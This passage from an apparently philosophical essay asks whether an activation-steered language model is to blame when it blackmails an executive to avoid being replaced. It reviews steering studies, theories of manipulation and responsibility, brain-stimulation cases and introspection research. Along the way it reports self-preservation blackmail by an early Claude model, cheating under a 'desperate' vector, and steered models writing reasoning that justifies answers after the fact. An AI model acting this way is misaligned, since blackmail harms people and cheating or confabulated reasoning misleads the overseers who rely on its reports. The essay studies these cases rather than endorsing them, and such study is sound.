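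With the invented values b = −2, a = 2, γ = 0.5 and k = 0.5, L is −2 without steering or examples, and the probability is 12%. Steering at α = 1.5 adds 3, which raises L to 1 and the probability to 73%. To cancel this, the prompt would need contrary evidence that lowers L by 3, which means evidence about 20 times more likely if the character is the wrong one. If contrary examples count as much as supporting ones, 0.5√N must equal 3, so N is 36. Doubling the steering strength adds 6 instead of 3, and cancelling that takes 144 examples.

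Bigelow and colleagues tested the reverse of this case, steering the model away from the target character while adding examples that supported it. They didn't test this exact case, because all their examples supported the character. With the invented values, α = −1.5 lowers L to −5, and the model needs 100 examples instead of 16 to reach an even chance. In the real data, the crossover points predicted by the equation had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones.

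Pereboom's egoistic strength units add up in the same way, since a pay rise only increases the number of units needed for murder. If steering works like this, it adds a push toward one option and leaves the model able to weigh reasons, so the steered model is still reasons-responsive. But a big enough push would make that irrelevant in practice. With the values above, cancelling a push of 30 would take 3,600 contrary examples.

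### Where the equation fails

At such strengths the equation would no longer hold. Bigelow and colleagues found the predicted pattern only within a limited range of steering strengths, and in some other models steering had no clear effect. *Why Steering Works* (2026) adds a term for the ability a model loses as steering pushes its activations out of their normal range. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), coherence scores averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting, and steered models often lost track of what the user had asked, in which case they couldn't have been weighing the reasons in the question.

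Even when the output is coherent, steering doesn't always shift the log-odds of a response by a constant amount. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) concerns words that imply more than they state, as "some" often implies "not all". Models draw this inference more readily for some words than for others. Steering at a fixed strength made four models draw it more often overall, but the ranking of words by how often they prompted it was hardly related to the ranking before steering. Adding the same amount to every word's log-odds would have preserved the ranking.

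The equation also covers only two options at a time, and it describes average behaviour without showing that anything inside the model performs Bayesian inference. More importantly here, its evidence consists of sample answers. A model can pick up from thirty-six answers in character which character to continue, but not why blackmail is wrong. Egoism also isn't obviously a prior belief. An egoist may believe everything a kinder person does but give other people's interests less weight. A vector that worked like that would reduce γ, the weight of the evidence, instead of adding a constant, and would make the model less responsive to moral reasons.

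### Changing an answer and changing a state

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, distinguish three interpretations of a successful edit, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

- Direct output effect: an edit at the very end of the computation changes the answer.
- Downstream control: an edit earlier on changes what the later layers do.
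- Computational state: later steps use the edited value as they would use one that the model had worked out for itself.

Mental arithmetic illustrates the difference between the last two. Suppose a device is meant to change the running total in your head from 12 to 20. If you then say 25 when asked to add 5, and 40 when asked to double it, you are calculating from the new total. If you say 25 both times, the device is only making you give that answer.

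Shih and colleagues built a case that passes this test. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to track its position in an abstract game, where part of the position depends on the order of the moves. They then reversed that part inside the model without changing the written record. In two versions of the game, the model applied the next move to the altered position 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match.

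They then examined ordinary steering in Qwen2.5-7B, which had to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama 3.1 8B, which had to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten worked examples with the answers shuffled, which hid the task, and a steering vector restored the right behaviour. If the vector worked by recreating the model's activation on correct examples, copying that activation into the shuffled run should work too. Copying it at a single layer had less than 2% of the effect of copying the natural activations at all the remaining layers, while the steering vector had 54% of that effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. But the vector was 77 times as large as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama, and it did almost nothing when scaled down to the natural size.

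The researchers also subtracted the vector a few layers after adding it. The effect disappeared unless they subtracted it late in the network, so there was no sign that the model had quickly turned the push into a lasting state of its own. They then swapped the labels for the right and wrong answers. The unsteered models usually followed the swap, but the effect of steering did not. If steering had pushed the models towards the right answer, its effect should have moved with the label.

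These vectors therefore achieved downstream control, but there is no evidence that they set a state the model reasoned from. Pereboom's button must set such a state, because Plum reasons from the egoism it produces. However, Shih and colleagues studied only one task in each model, chosen because steering worked well there, and the relevant state could be spread over several tokens or layers. The "desperate" vector might behave differently. It was reportedly only 5% of the size of a typical activation, although we can't tell from that figure how it compares with the natural difference between a calm state and a desperate one.

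### What answers and written reasoning can show

Steering can change how a model reaches an answer without changing the answer. Xu and Sun point out that a Kantian and a utilitarian may both refuse to deceive a friend, the Kantian because deceit uses the friend merely as a means and the utilitarian because the lie would do more harm than good. A vector that replaced one way of reasoning with the other would not change the refusal. Steering can also change the answer while the reasoning process stays the same. In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, steering that moves L from −0.1 to 0.1 changes which answer is more likely, although the model weighs evidence as before.

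A model's written reasoning may not show whether steering worked through its reasoning or around it. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied small models deciding whether to use a software tool. A simple classifier could usually predict the decision from the activations before the model had written any reasoning. Steering along the direction for that decision reversed it in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool available set the volume. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play music, while the steered model noted the same problem and then set the volume to 100.

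After a reversal, the reasoning often supported the new decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes something similar when steering pushes a model towards a wrong answer. The model's reasoning then contains invented premises or conclusions that don't follow. Here steering seems to bypass the reasoning, which only justifies the answer afterwards. However, *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that steering overcomes refusals far more often when the model can write new reasoning than when researchers hold the reasoning fixed. This suggests that the written reasoning helps cause the decision, even when the reasoning is bad.

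Someone who rationalises can still respond to reasons. A person who talks himself into a third drink may still refuse it if he has to drive home. Sensible-looking reasoning isn't enough to show that a model is responding to reasons, since Claude sometimes cheated under the "desperate" vector while its reasoning stayed composed.

### Steering moral judgments

Some experiments steer moral judgments directly. Tlaie (2024), in *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, moved one model's answers towards different schools of ethics. The study is old for this field, and its openly available models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters. Most of the 2026 studies also use small models, so their results may not hold for the best current systems.

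In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) asked a model whether an action was acceptable, either citing a social rule or asking about the effects on the people involved. Shi found a direction in the model's activations that separated the two kinds of question, and adding it to the activations shifted the model's verdicts. But the direction partly tracked wording. On newly written questions, a classifier based on the activations identified the kind of question 59% of the time, compared with 75% for a simple keyword detector. Shi calls the result sensitivity to a style of moral reasoning and doesn't claim that the model has adopted a moral theory.

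Xu and Sun's main experiment gives another reason for caution. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a written instruction to reason as a Kantian made the answers more Kantian and less utilitarian, and the reverse instruction did the opposite. Steering vectors for the two theories moved both scores alike, and sometimes produced word-for-word identical answers. Each vector mostly pushed the model to apply some ethical framework, not a particular one. *Where Paths Split* (2026) proposes a more precise method, which intervenes only where the frameworks compete inside the model. Xu and Sun tested the kind of direction this method relies on. Added at one layer and at its natural size, it had about a tenth of the effect of an instruction. Larger sizes reached a quarter to four tenths of the instruction's effect before quality suffered. Xu and Sun scored the reasons in the answers, not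 the verdicts, so the vectors could still differ in which acts they lead the model to favour.

Steering can change a model's choices as well as what it says. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a model had to decide how much of a sum of money to give away. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with an altruism vector. At high steering strengths, its stated reasons sometimes didn't match its final choice, and very strong steering away from altruism also made it give more.

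*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) has the most relevant result for reasons-responsiveness. Sauter and Schirmer gave 22 models dilemmas such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages, then changed a morally relevant detail, for instance by making the hostages the decision-maker's family. Most of these changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Sauter and Schirmer also report that steering can reliably raise or lower a model's sensitivity to such details. So a steering vector can change how much the circumstances affect a model's verdict, as well as which verdict it starts from.

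### A test of reasons-responsiveness

Researchers could test directly whether a steered model is reasons-responsive by keeping the vector and its strength fixed while varying the reasons against the act. In the blackmail scenario, the emails could make the likely harm to the executive trivial, serious or fatal. Researchers would measure how often the model chose blackmail at each level of harm, with and without steering, and compare the two curves.

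The results in the table are invented. In the third column, steering adds 3 to the log-odds at every level. In the fourth, steering almost eliminates the influence of the reasons.

| Strength of the reasons against blackmail | No steering | Steering shifts the curve | Steering flattens the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 98% | 88% |
| 2 | 27% | 88% | 86% |
| 4 | 5% | 50% | 83% |
| 6 | 1% | 12% | 80% |

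An experiment at level 2 alone would hardly distinguish the two kinds of steering. At level 6, one model nearly always refrains and the other nearly always goes ahead. The model that refrains is still reasons-responsive, although it needs stronger reasons than before, while the other barely responds to reasons at all. Steering could also make the rate go up and down with no relation to the strength of the reasons.

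The experiment would need two controls. A random vector of the same size would show whether any disturbance flattens the curve. Irrelevant additions to the emails would show whether the model was responding to reasons or just to extra text. Researchers should also compare log-odds, because a rate already close to 100% can't rise much further and may look flat even when the log-odds are still changing.

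Nobody appears to have published this test with moral reasons against a harmful act. The closest experiment, in *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), offered Qwen3-4B choices such as a certain $5 or a 10% chance of $100, and varied how much better or worse the gamble was on average. Without emotional influence, the model switched to gambling almost exactly where the gamble became the better bet. When a prompt told it to be afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the gamble was. A fear vector also made it more cautious, but it still gambled more as the gamble improved.

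In this case, steering left the model more responsive to the payoffs than prompting did, which is the opposite of what the contrast with persuasion suggests. But the prompt was an instruction to act afraid, not an argument. In Tak and colleagues' example, the prompted model works out that the gamble is better but declines it because the user wants it to show fear, so it is arguably responding to a different reason. The vector's effects were also smaller and less reliable than the prompt's, and results from choices about money in one small model may not carry over to choices about murder or blackmail.

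Other experiments have used parts of this design. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) offered models points for choosing a number and varied the stated pain or pleasure that came with the choice, but didn't use steering. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) added steering to a version of the same game and varied its strength. They averaged the results over their prompts at each strength, so the averages can't show whether steering changed how much the stated pain influenced the models' choices.

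A shifted curve wouldn't convince everyone that the model was responsible. Keshet argues that reasons never guide a language model's outputs, because a learned mapping from inputs to probabilities fully explains those outputs, and the model isn't committed to anything it writes. That objection applies equally to the unsteered model. Some philosophers also think that bypassing can excuse an agent who still responds to reasons. A flat curve would be more decisive, because it would show that steering had removed a capacity the unsteered model had.

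## If the act is the model's own, does the steering excuse it?

Compatibilists can easily excuse a model that steering has made unresponsive to reasons. The case is harder when steering only makes the model favor the act and the model could still have decided against it.

Suppose a model meets the conditions for responsibility when nobody is steering it. It is playing Alex, an email assistant that is about to be replaced, and an engineer wants it to blackmail the executive. The engineer tests the scenario with increasing amounts of the "desperate" vector and uses the smallest amount that produces blackmail. The model reads the emails, sees that it could use the affair as leverage, weighs the harm to the executive, and sends the threat. It would not have done so without the vector, and even with the vector it would have held back if the threat had been likely to get somebody killed.

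Buckareff might say there is no act here to excuse. If there is an act, philosophers who agree about every detail of the example still disagree about whether the model deserves blame.

### Views on which steering makes no difference

Pereboom thinks that nobody deserves blame in the basic sense, so he would not blame the model for this threat or for an unsteered one. He says he argues from cases of manipulation because most people start out assuming that wrongdoers deserve blame, and the bare idea that earlier causes determine everything often fails to change their minds. Imagining neuroscientists who control a person's actions with a button is more likely to do so. If we then remove the neuroscientists but suppose that other causes still determine what the person does, he sees no reason to start blaming the person. A language model suits this argument well because its parameters, the emails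 and the vector together fix the probability of every token. The model chose none of these, and without the vector, the parameters and the emails would still fix the probabilities.

Steering could still affect what is worth saying to the model. Pereboom distinguishes an "ought" that demands something of a person at a particular moment from one that recommends a way of behaving. If a husband could not control his abusive behaviour, it may be unfair to tell him that he ought to have done so. It can still make sense to recommend that he stop, if he could become able to and the recommendation might help. A model that blackmails people without steering has a tendency that such a recommendation might change. If the blackmail depended on the steering vector, switching off the vector would do more good than a recommendation.

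Harry Frankfurt accepted that causes beyond our control shape all of us, but he thought that a manipulator could give someone new feelings, or even a whole new character, and that the person would still be responsible for the choices that followed. If someone does something because he wants to, Frankfurt wrote, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Moore (2024) quotes this remark and argues against it in *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply*.

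On Frankfurt's view, the model is to blame if it wants to be moved by its desperation. Moore shows how strange this can look with a case in which a neuroscientist, having already made Plum want to kill White, stimulates another region of Plum's brain to make him approve of that desire. It is odd to think that this extra interference makes Plum responsible. Similarly, on this view, an engineer could make a blameless model blameworthy by adding a second vector that makes it approve of being moved by desperation. Frankfurt could accept this and say that the model now acts wholeheartedly, but few people who excused it before would change their minds.

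Michael McKenna's hard-line reply starts with Case 4, at the other end of Pereboom's series, where nobody has manipulated Plum. McKenna thinks an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in that case. As De Marco and Cyr explain, McKenna then uses Pereboom's own steps from case to case to conclude that this person should also be undecided about whether Plum is responsible in Case 1, so the manipulation argument loses its first premise.

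We can construct a series of cases like this for the model. In the first, genuine emails make the model desperate and it resorts to blackmail. In the second, an engineer plants a false email that has the same effect. In the third, the engineer sends no email but sets the activations close to what it would have produced. In the last, the engineer adds the steering vector. Moore describes a similar series by Maria Sekatskaya. It starts with a colleague giving Plum new information. In the middle cases, Plum hallucinates the colleague or falsely remembers the conversation. In the last, a neuroscientist implants the desire to kill. Sekatskaya judges Plum responsible in every case.

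A critic could object that a vector, unlike a false email, gives the model nothing to check. Moore's own series of cases runs in the opposite direction, starting with a device that jerks Plum's arm so that he shoots White. Nobody would blame Plum for that. The device then moves back along his nerves and into his brain, one neuron at a time, until it produces the desire to kill. If moving it by one neuron never changes whether Plum is to blame, he is still blameless at the end.

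An engineer could do much the same to a model by forcing it to output the words of the threat and then moving the intervention back one layer at a time. When the engineer forces the words, nothing in the model can respond to the emails. Each step back leaves one more layer that can respond to them, so a long series of steps may lead from no responsibility to some, even if no single step seems to matter.

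Moore allows that the competing series might produce a stalemate. He tries to break it by arguing that an agent isn't responsible for an act completely caused by forces beyond its control, but compatibilists deny this. A stalemate is enough for McKenna, who only needs to stop Pereboom's argument. The steered model would then be as open to blame for its threat as if it had made the threat without steering.

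Some hard-liners add that we should look at the choice from the agent's side. Sofia Jeppsson's example is the Hologram Doctor, a television character who is a computer program. Viewers follow his reasons and mostly forget that an engineer programmed him, so they don't find him blameless. Moore answers that an agent can be badly wrong about what is causing its experiences. If a scientist stimulated Plum's brain to make him feel sand under his feet, he would still be in the laboratory. That is a good reason to take the vector into account, but it doesn't show that a decision with an outside cause can't also be the model's own, which is the point in dispute.

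### Can a model be to blame without being autonomous?

Moore also gives an example that makes the hard-line reply particularly uncomfortable. An actress badly wants a part, and a casting agent will give it to her only if she sleeps with him. While she hesitates, he slips her a pill that slightly strengthens her desire for the job, and she agrees. Moore concludes that she is neither free nor responsible. It is hard to believe that she freely consented, but consent may require more than responsibility does.

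John Martin Fischer has defended the hard-line reply with a distinction of this kind. According to De Marco and Cyr, he suggests that our reactions to manipulated people are really about autonomy, and that a person can be responsible without being autonomous. An autonomous person, roughly, governs themselves by their own values and motives. The steered model wasn't doing that, because the engineer's steering made the difference. But it recognized the reasons against blackmail and would have acted on stronger ones, so it may still be to blame. This would explain why someone might blame the model and also think the engineer had wronged it.

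The main difficulty is that some of our reactions seem to be directly about what someone deserves. Alfred Mele imagines manipulators who replace the values of a killer called Chuck with those of a kind woman. Chuck then does charitable things that would once have been unthinkable for him, and many people judge that he deserves no credit for them. If they are right, Chuck lacks moral responsibility for these acts as well as autonomy.

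### What Sweet Sally lost

Bypassing theorists give a soft-line reply that appeals to the agent's history. Their standard example is Mele's Sweet Sally, a kind woman who wakes up with a killer's values after psychologists copy them from Chuck. As a boy, Chuck enjoyed torturing animals but had mixed feelings about it, and he deliberately trained himself to stop having those mixed feelings. By the time they kill, Chuck and Sally have similar values and reason about equally well, yet many people blame Chuck and excuse Sally. Bypassing theorists say this is because the psychologists bypassed Sally's own judgment, as the dean's brainwashers bypassed Beth's.

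Bypassing can't be an excuse by itself. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, discusses Carl, who has sworn off snacks. A manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him an occasional urge to eat one. Carl can resist these urges and usually does, and when he gives in he seems as responsible as he would be for giving in to an ordinary urge.

Mele therefore proposes a much narrower condition. An agent is not directly responsible for an act if all of these are true:

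- For years, the agent's values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing.
- The agent was responsible for having values like that.
- Very recent bypassing, which the agent neither agreed to nor was responsible for, suddenly and radically changed those values and made the act attractive.
- Because of the change, the agent either sees the act as so clearly right that doing anything else is out of the question, or can do something else only because of values that the bypassing put there.

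Sally meets this condition, but the steered model probably doesn't. The early version of Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail without any steering, and if the model in the example is similar, its values never ruled blackmail out. The engineer also erased none of the dispositions that came from training, and they would have held the model back if a life had been at stake. Plum doesn't meet the condition either, because he was already selfish enough to consider murder. This doesn't prove that Plum or the model is responsible, since either might have some other excuse.

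An engineer could match Sally's case more closely by starting with a model that had never shown any inclination towards blackmail, removing the directions that carry its concern for other people, and adding a motive that nothing left in the model could oppose.

Under the theory that Fischer developed with Mark Ravizza, a much smaller change can excuse an agent. An agent is responsible for an act only if the act comes from a reasons-responsive process, which they call a mechanism, and that mechanism is the agent's own. Fischer explains in *Review of Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life, by Derk Pereboom* that an agent comes to own a mechanism by taking responsibility for it. The agent must see that its choices have effects in the world and accept that other people can fairly respond to those choices with attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. It must also base this view of itself on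 evidence.

Fischer is unsure whether Plum is responsible in Case 1 and admits that he may not have been consistent about manipulation. He thinks that if Plum isn't responsible, the reason is that the neuroscientists replaced Plum's own way of reasoning with one Plum had never taken responsibility for. In Case 2 they only gave Plum his initial dispositions, and he then took responsibility for his reasoning much as other people do. The steered model might have the same excuse as Plum in Case 1 if it had taken responsibility for how it decides without the vector but not for how it decides with it.

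Pereboom replies that a fan who behaves badly because his team has lost is still reasoning with his own mechanism, and that Plum is too after one press of the button. If every passing influence replaced a person's mechanism, people would rarely reason with their own.

It is unclear how to count mechanisms in a language model. Adding a constant vector to the activations leaves the network unchanged, but changing a bias can have the same effect, and that does alter the network. Fischer would have to say whether the edited model is like Plum in Case 1 or in Case 2. Case 1 seems closer if the model has no chance to take responsibility for its new way of deciding before it acts.

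### Does the engineer's plan matter?

Other soft-line replies focus on the manipulator. De Marco and Cyr (2024) survey several in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*. One of the simplest is that the victim is the manipulator's tool. Marcela Herdova lists features that make one agent the tool of another. The manipulator covertly ensures that the tool acts in a certain way, has an interest in the result, and could have made the tool act differently if they had wanted to. The manipulator also bypasses the tool's reasoning or shapes it to suit the plan. The engineer in the example has nearly all of these features.

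Kadri Vihvelin argues that Pereboom faces a dilemma if we excuse Plum because he is the neuroscientists' tool. If that is a good reason to excuse him, Plum differs from ordinary people, whom nobody is using. If it is a bad reason, our reaction to the case is not evidence that he is blameless. Likewise, being the engineer's tool either gives the steered model an excuse that the unsteered model lacks, or gives us no reason to excuse it.

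Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias take an act's causal source to be the earlier event that best predicts the act, both when we vary the event and when we vary the circumstances. With no medical help nearby, for example, a shot to either the heart or the leg may kill someone. But the shot to the heart has a more stable connection with the death, because fewer changes in the circumstances would have saved the victim.

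Deery and Nahmias take their main case from Mele. A goddess called Diana creates a fertilised egg that will grow into a man called Ernie, and she designs it so that he will do a particular thing 30 years later. She foresees anything that could distract Ernie and allows for it, which he can't do. Her decision therefore predicts the act better than his does. On their account, Diana is the source of the act, and Ernie is not responsible, or not fully.

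For the steered model, the result depends on whether the engineer rehearses the run. An engineer who has rehearsed all of it is a little like Diana. If the executive had been going to offer to keep Alex running, the engineer would have seen in rehearsal that the model made no threat, and would have raised the steering strength. An engineer who picks a strength and runs the model on live email can't prepare for such an offer. The offer would spoil the plan, but the model's decision after reading it would still predict what the model did. So the source of the threat is probably the engineer if the run was rehearsed, and the model if it wasn't.

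De Marco and Cyr object that the manipulator's skill and luck shouldn't matter so much. They imagine a trainee neurosurgeon who, by pure luck, turns a kind woman called Nelida into a killer on his first attempt. Most of his later patients die, and one survivor becomes obsessed with petting penguins. Because his decisions don't reliably predict what his patients will do, Deery and Nahmias's account locates the source of the murder in Nelida's own decision and can't excuse her. But she seems just as blameless as Sally. The objection matters for language models because steering can be unreliable too.

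Robyn Repko Waller's view avoids this problem because it reduces blame for whatever the manipulator effectively intends, whether or not skill was involved. But it has trouble with cases where the manipulator makes a mistake. De Marco and Cyr imagine psychologists who want Sally to kill one neighbour, George, and accidentally make her kill another. She seems no more to blame than if the plan had worked. Similarly, if an engineer had wanted blackmail when a large amount of "anger" made Claude reveal the affair instead, Waller's view would not reduce the model's blame for the disclosure, though it would have reduced its blame for blackmail.

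### The same vector from a faulty chip

Now suppose there is no engineer. A faulty chip corrupts some of the model's numbers during the run, and by coincidence the error exactly matches the "desperate" vector at the strength the engineer would have chosen. The later layers receive the same input as before, so if the software always picks the most probable token, the model sends the same threat. A real fault would almost never do this, but a software bug could easily switch on a vector that somebody had stored for another purpose.

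In a similar case about a person, an electromagnetic storm changes a kind woman named Natalie in her sleep, just as the psychologists changed Sally, and Natalie kills her neighbour. De Marco and Cyr expect that many people who excuse Sally will also excuse Natalie. Pereboom makes the same point with his machine that nobody designed. If they are right, the excuse doesn't require a manipulator. Philosophers who excuse Sally because someone manipulated her have to say that Natalie is responsible, and many of them accept this.

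Xiaofei Liu defends that conclusion with a case called Machine Induction. A machine that no agent designed or controls sends out random radio signals, and Plum grows up surrounded by them. The signals shape his character and prompt particular thoughts, but he reasons like anyone else and meets the compatibilist conditions. Liu sees no relevant difference between this Plum and an ordinary person in a deterministic world, and concludes that Plum is responsible when he kills White.

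Liu then argues that bypassing theorists face a dilemma. If they excuse this Plum, they must excuse everyone whose acts are determined by earlier causes, and so give up compatibilism. If they blame him, they must also blame a Plum who receives the same signals from a manipulator, which is the hard-line reply they wanted to avoid.

De Marco answers that Liu's description covers at least two cases. If the signals suddenly reverse Plum's values, as the psychologists reversed Sally's, he isn't responsible, but this doesn't affect the responsibility of ordinary people, who rarely go through anything like it. If the signals only prompt him, as a friend's provoking remark could, he is responsible, and it isn't hard to accept that he would be even if a person had sent them. McKenna compares small interventions of this kind to the effects of indigestion or a spike in blood sugar.

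The fault in the chip can also be large or small. If the fault left nothing in the model that could oppose the new motive, a bypassing theorist could excuse the threat without knowing whether a fault or an engineer caused the change. In the example, the fault only strengthened a motive the model probably already had. Mele's condition then gives the model no excuse in either run.

Of the views so far, only the ones that focus on the manipulator treat the two runs differently. De Marco and Cyr give a pair of cases that makes this difference hard to defend. In the first, Mac is driving to his next victim with a machine that rewrites people's values. His coffee cup falls on the button while the machine happens to be pointing at Claudia, who is asleep on a passing bus. When she gets home, she kills her neighbour. In the second, the same accident happens, but Claudia is the victim Mac was on his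 way to use the machine on. De Marco and Cyr suspect that, on Deery and Nahmias's account, the source of the murder is Claudia in the first case and Mac in the second, even though the accident changed her in the same way in both.

Suppose a bug switches on a model's stored steering vector an hour before an engineer was going to use it. It is hard to believe that the model's blame depends on what the engineer had planned.

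If the fault excuses the model as much as the engineer's steering does, the engineer's intentions are not what excuses it. They may still be good evidence about what happened inside the model, since someone who wants a particular act will look for a vector that produces it. They also bear on what the engineer deserves, which is a separate question. If the fault doesn't excuse the model, any excuse would have to come from the engineer's plan alone, and the cases of Nelida and Claudia suggest that a plan can't provide one.

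### A model's earlier values also came from others

Sally was responsible for the values she lost, but a model gets its earlier values from training that other people designed. Steering might therefore seem to replace one set of values that came from other people with another. So views on which responsibility depends on an agent's history can't simply treat the model like Sally.

Mele's condition, as he states it, would never excuse a steered model, because no model would be responsible for the values it had before the steering. But De Marco points out that Mele thinks the other three parts are enough to show that an agent isn't responsible. Those three parts alone would excuse a model if its settled values had ruled the act out, whoever put them there, and nothing in those values could still oppose the new motive. This seems right, since we excuse Sally partly because murder was so foreign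 to her.

Fischer and Ravizza's theory raises the different question of whether a model has ever taken responsibility for anything. Developers can train a model to say that it is accountable for its choices. Fischer agrees that a manipulator could implant the beliefs involved in taking responsibility. He rules out such cases by requiring that the beliefs be based on evidence, though he says the idea needs more work. A model that calls itself accountable only because its training rewarded those words would not meet this requirement. It would never have owned its way of deciding, so steering could not take that ownership away. A model that had learned from the results of its own actions that its choices affect people would have a better claim to ownership, and steering might then excuse it.

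De Marco adds that even a radical change need not excuse an agent forever. Someone in Sally's position can become responsible for acts that come from her new values once she has had an opportunity to shed them, learn to resist them or fit them in with the rest of her outlook. A model that carries nothing over from one conversation to the next may never get that opportunity, so each steered run would put it in Sally's position just after the change.

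Bypassing theorists can excuse a steered model without also excusing an unsteered one. They can't excuse Ernie, because Diana made him from scratch and he had no earlier capacities for her to bypass. This is usually a problem for their view, but it helps them here. Training also starts from scratch, while steering bypasses capacities the model already has. The distinction is less clear for later rounds of training, which change a network that can already reason to some extent.

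Philosophers who focus on the manipulator, by contrast, can excuse Ernie, but they may also have to excuse an unsteered model for anything its developers deliberately trained it to do. That excuse wouldn't cover blackmail, which developers try to prevent. On these views, steering therefore gives the model a new excuse for the threat, but might not give it one for an act its developers had already planned.

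Some philosophers would go further and excuse every model. Moore describes Suzie Instant, whom God creates as an adult with values that lead her to kill White a few moments later. Excusing Suzie because she had no part in forming her values is close to Hakli and Mäkelä's objection from engineered history, which also applies to unsteered models.

Even McKenna's hard-line reply has to change a little for models. He once suggested that manipulated people are fully responsible for what they do but responsible for fewer things than the rest of us, because we can also be responsible for the characters we act from. If a model was never responsible for its character, it doesn't lose that responsibility when it is steered.

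### The verdicts compared

The table shows what each view implies about the model in the example. The model is assumed to be responsible when unsteered, unless the view rules that out.

| Position | Engineer adds the vector | Fault adds the same vector | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereboom | No basic desert | No basic desert | Whether causes beyond the model's control produced its decision |
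| Frankfurt | To blame | To blame | Whether the model wants to act on its desperation |
| McKenna | As open to blame as without steering | The same | Whether the model still meets the compatibilist conditions |
| Fischer, separating autonomy from responsibility | To blame, though not autonomous | The same | Whether the model still responds to reasons |
| Fischer and Ravizza on ownership | Excused, if the vector replaces the model's own mechanism | The same | Whether the model had taken responsibility for how it decides |
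| Mele, without the requirement of responsibility for earlier values | No excuse from this condition | The same | Whether the model's earlier values ruled out blackmail and could still oppose it |
| Deery and Nahmias | Wholly or partly excused, if the engineer controls the outcome closely enough | To blame | Whether the model's own decision is the causal source of the threat |
| Herdova | Wholly or partly excused | No excuse from being a tool | Whether somebody is using the model to get the threat sent |

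## Can stimulated people and steered models tell that an act is not theirs?

If someone asked Plum why he killed White, he would probably say that he stood to gain from it. He wouldn't mention the neuroscientists, because nothing he experienced would reveal their involvement. Plum is hypothetical, but surgeons have been able to ask real patients, who are sometimes awake while an electrode stimulates their brains. Since 2025, researchers have asked language models similar questions while steering them. If agents could reliably tell manipulated acts from their own, their testimony would be good evidence about whether to excuse them.

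### What patients say about stimulated acts

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield operated on people with epilepsy under local anaesthetic and stimulated the surface of the brain to map it before cutting. In *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975), he recalls that when he made a patient's hand move by stimulating the motor cortex and asked about it, the answer was always something like "I didn't do that. You did." Patients who made a sound under stimulation told him that he had pulled it out of them. Penfield also wrote that stimulating the cortex had never made anyone believe or decide anything, so he never produced a decision like Plum's.

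A patient of José Delgado, a physiologist at Yale, reacted very differently. In *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969), Delgado describes stimulating the patient's internal capsule, a bundle of fibres deep in the brain. The patient turned his head and moved slowly from side to side, as if looking for something. Delgado repeated the stimulation six times over two days. Each time, the patient took the movements for his own and gave a sensible reason, such as that he was looking for his slippers, had heard a noise or was restless.

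The patient may have invented these reasons afterwards, but Delgado thought the stimulation might instead have caused a hallucination, which then led the patient to look around. If the patient did seem to hear a noise, his explanation was correct, and he was acting on a false belief that the electrode had given him.

In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues published *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, a study of seven patients who were awake during brain surgery. Weak stimulation of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, made patients want to move a hand, arm or foot, or to move their lips and talk. Stronger stimulation in the same areas made them believe they had moved or talked, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. When the surgeons stimulated the premotor cortex, further forward, the patients' mouths and limbs moved, but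 the patients firmly denied having moved.

There were only seven patients, and all of them had something wrong with their brains. But general confusion would not explain why stimulating one region produced an intention without a movement, while stimulating another produced a movement without an intention. The results fit a common theory in neuroscience that the feeling of having acted comes largely from the brain's plan for the movement and its prediction of the result, and much less from the movement itself.

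Deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that can run for years, sometimes changes preferences more complicated than a desire to lick your lips. In 2014 Mantione, Figee and Denys described a man whose electrodes were treating his obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some months after the treatment began, he developed a passion for Johnny Cash, whose songs made him feel like the hero of a film. When the battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites. He doesn't seem to have experienced the new taste as foreign while he had it.

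In a more troubling Dutch case, reported by Leentjens and colleagues in 2004, a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease became manic under stimulation and ran up serious debts. Reducing the stimulation ended the mania but left him bedridden. While he was not being stimulated and his doctors judged him competent, he chose to have the stimulation and live in a psychiatric hospital. He could consider the device's effects while it was not affecting him.

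These are single cases, and they may give a misleading idea of how often such changes happen. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues have argued that much of the ethical debate about stimulation and personality rests on a handful of reports. Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it can also change people's behaviour. Still, the cases suggest that people disown a movement imposed from outside but may accept one that comes with an urge or a reason, even if the electrode also produced that urge or reason.

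### Asking Claude about an injected concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked whether Anthropic's models could notice steering. The method, called concept injection, is to add a concept's steering vector and see whether the model can report it. Lindsey made vectors for 50 ordinary words, such as "bread", "dust" and "secrecy".

The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on some trials. It then asked whether the model detected one and, if so, what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued through the answer. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, said that there was an injected thought and named the right concept. The model also had to report the thought before it mentioned the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection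 from its own output.

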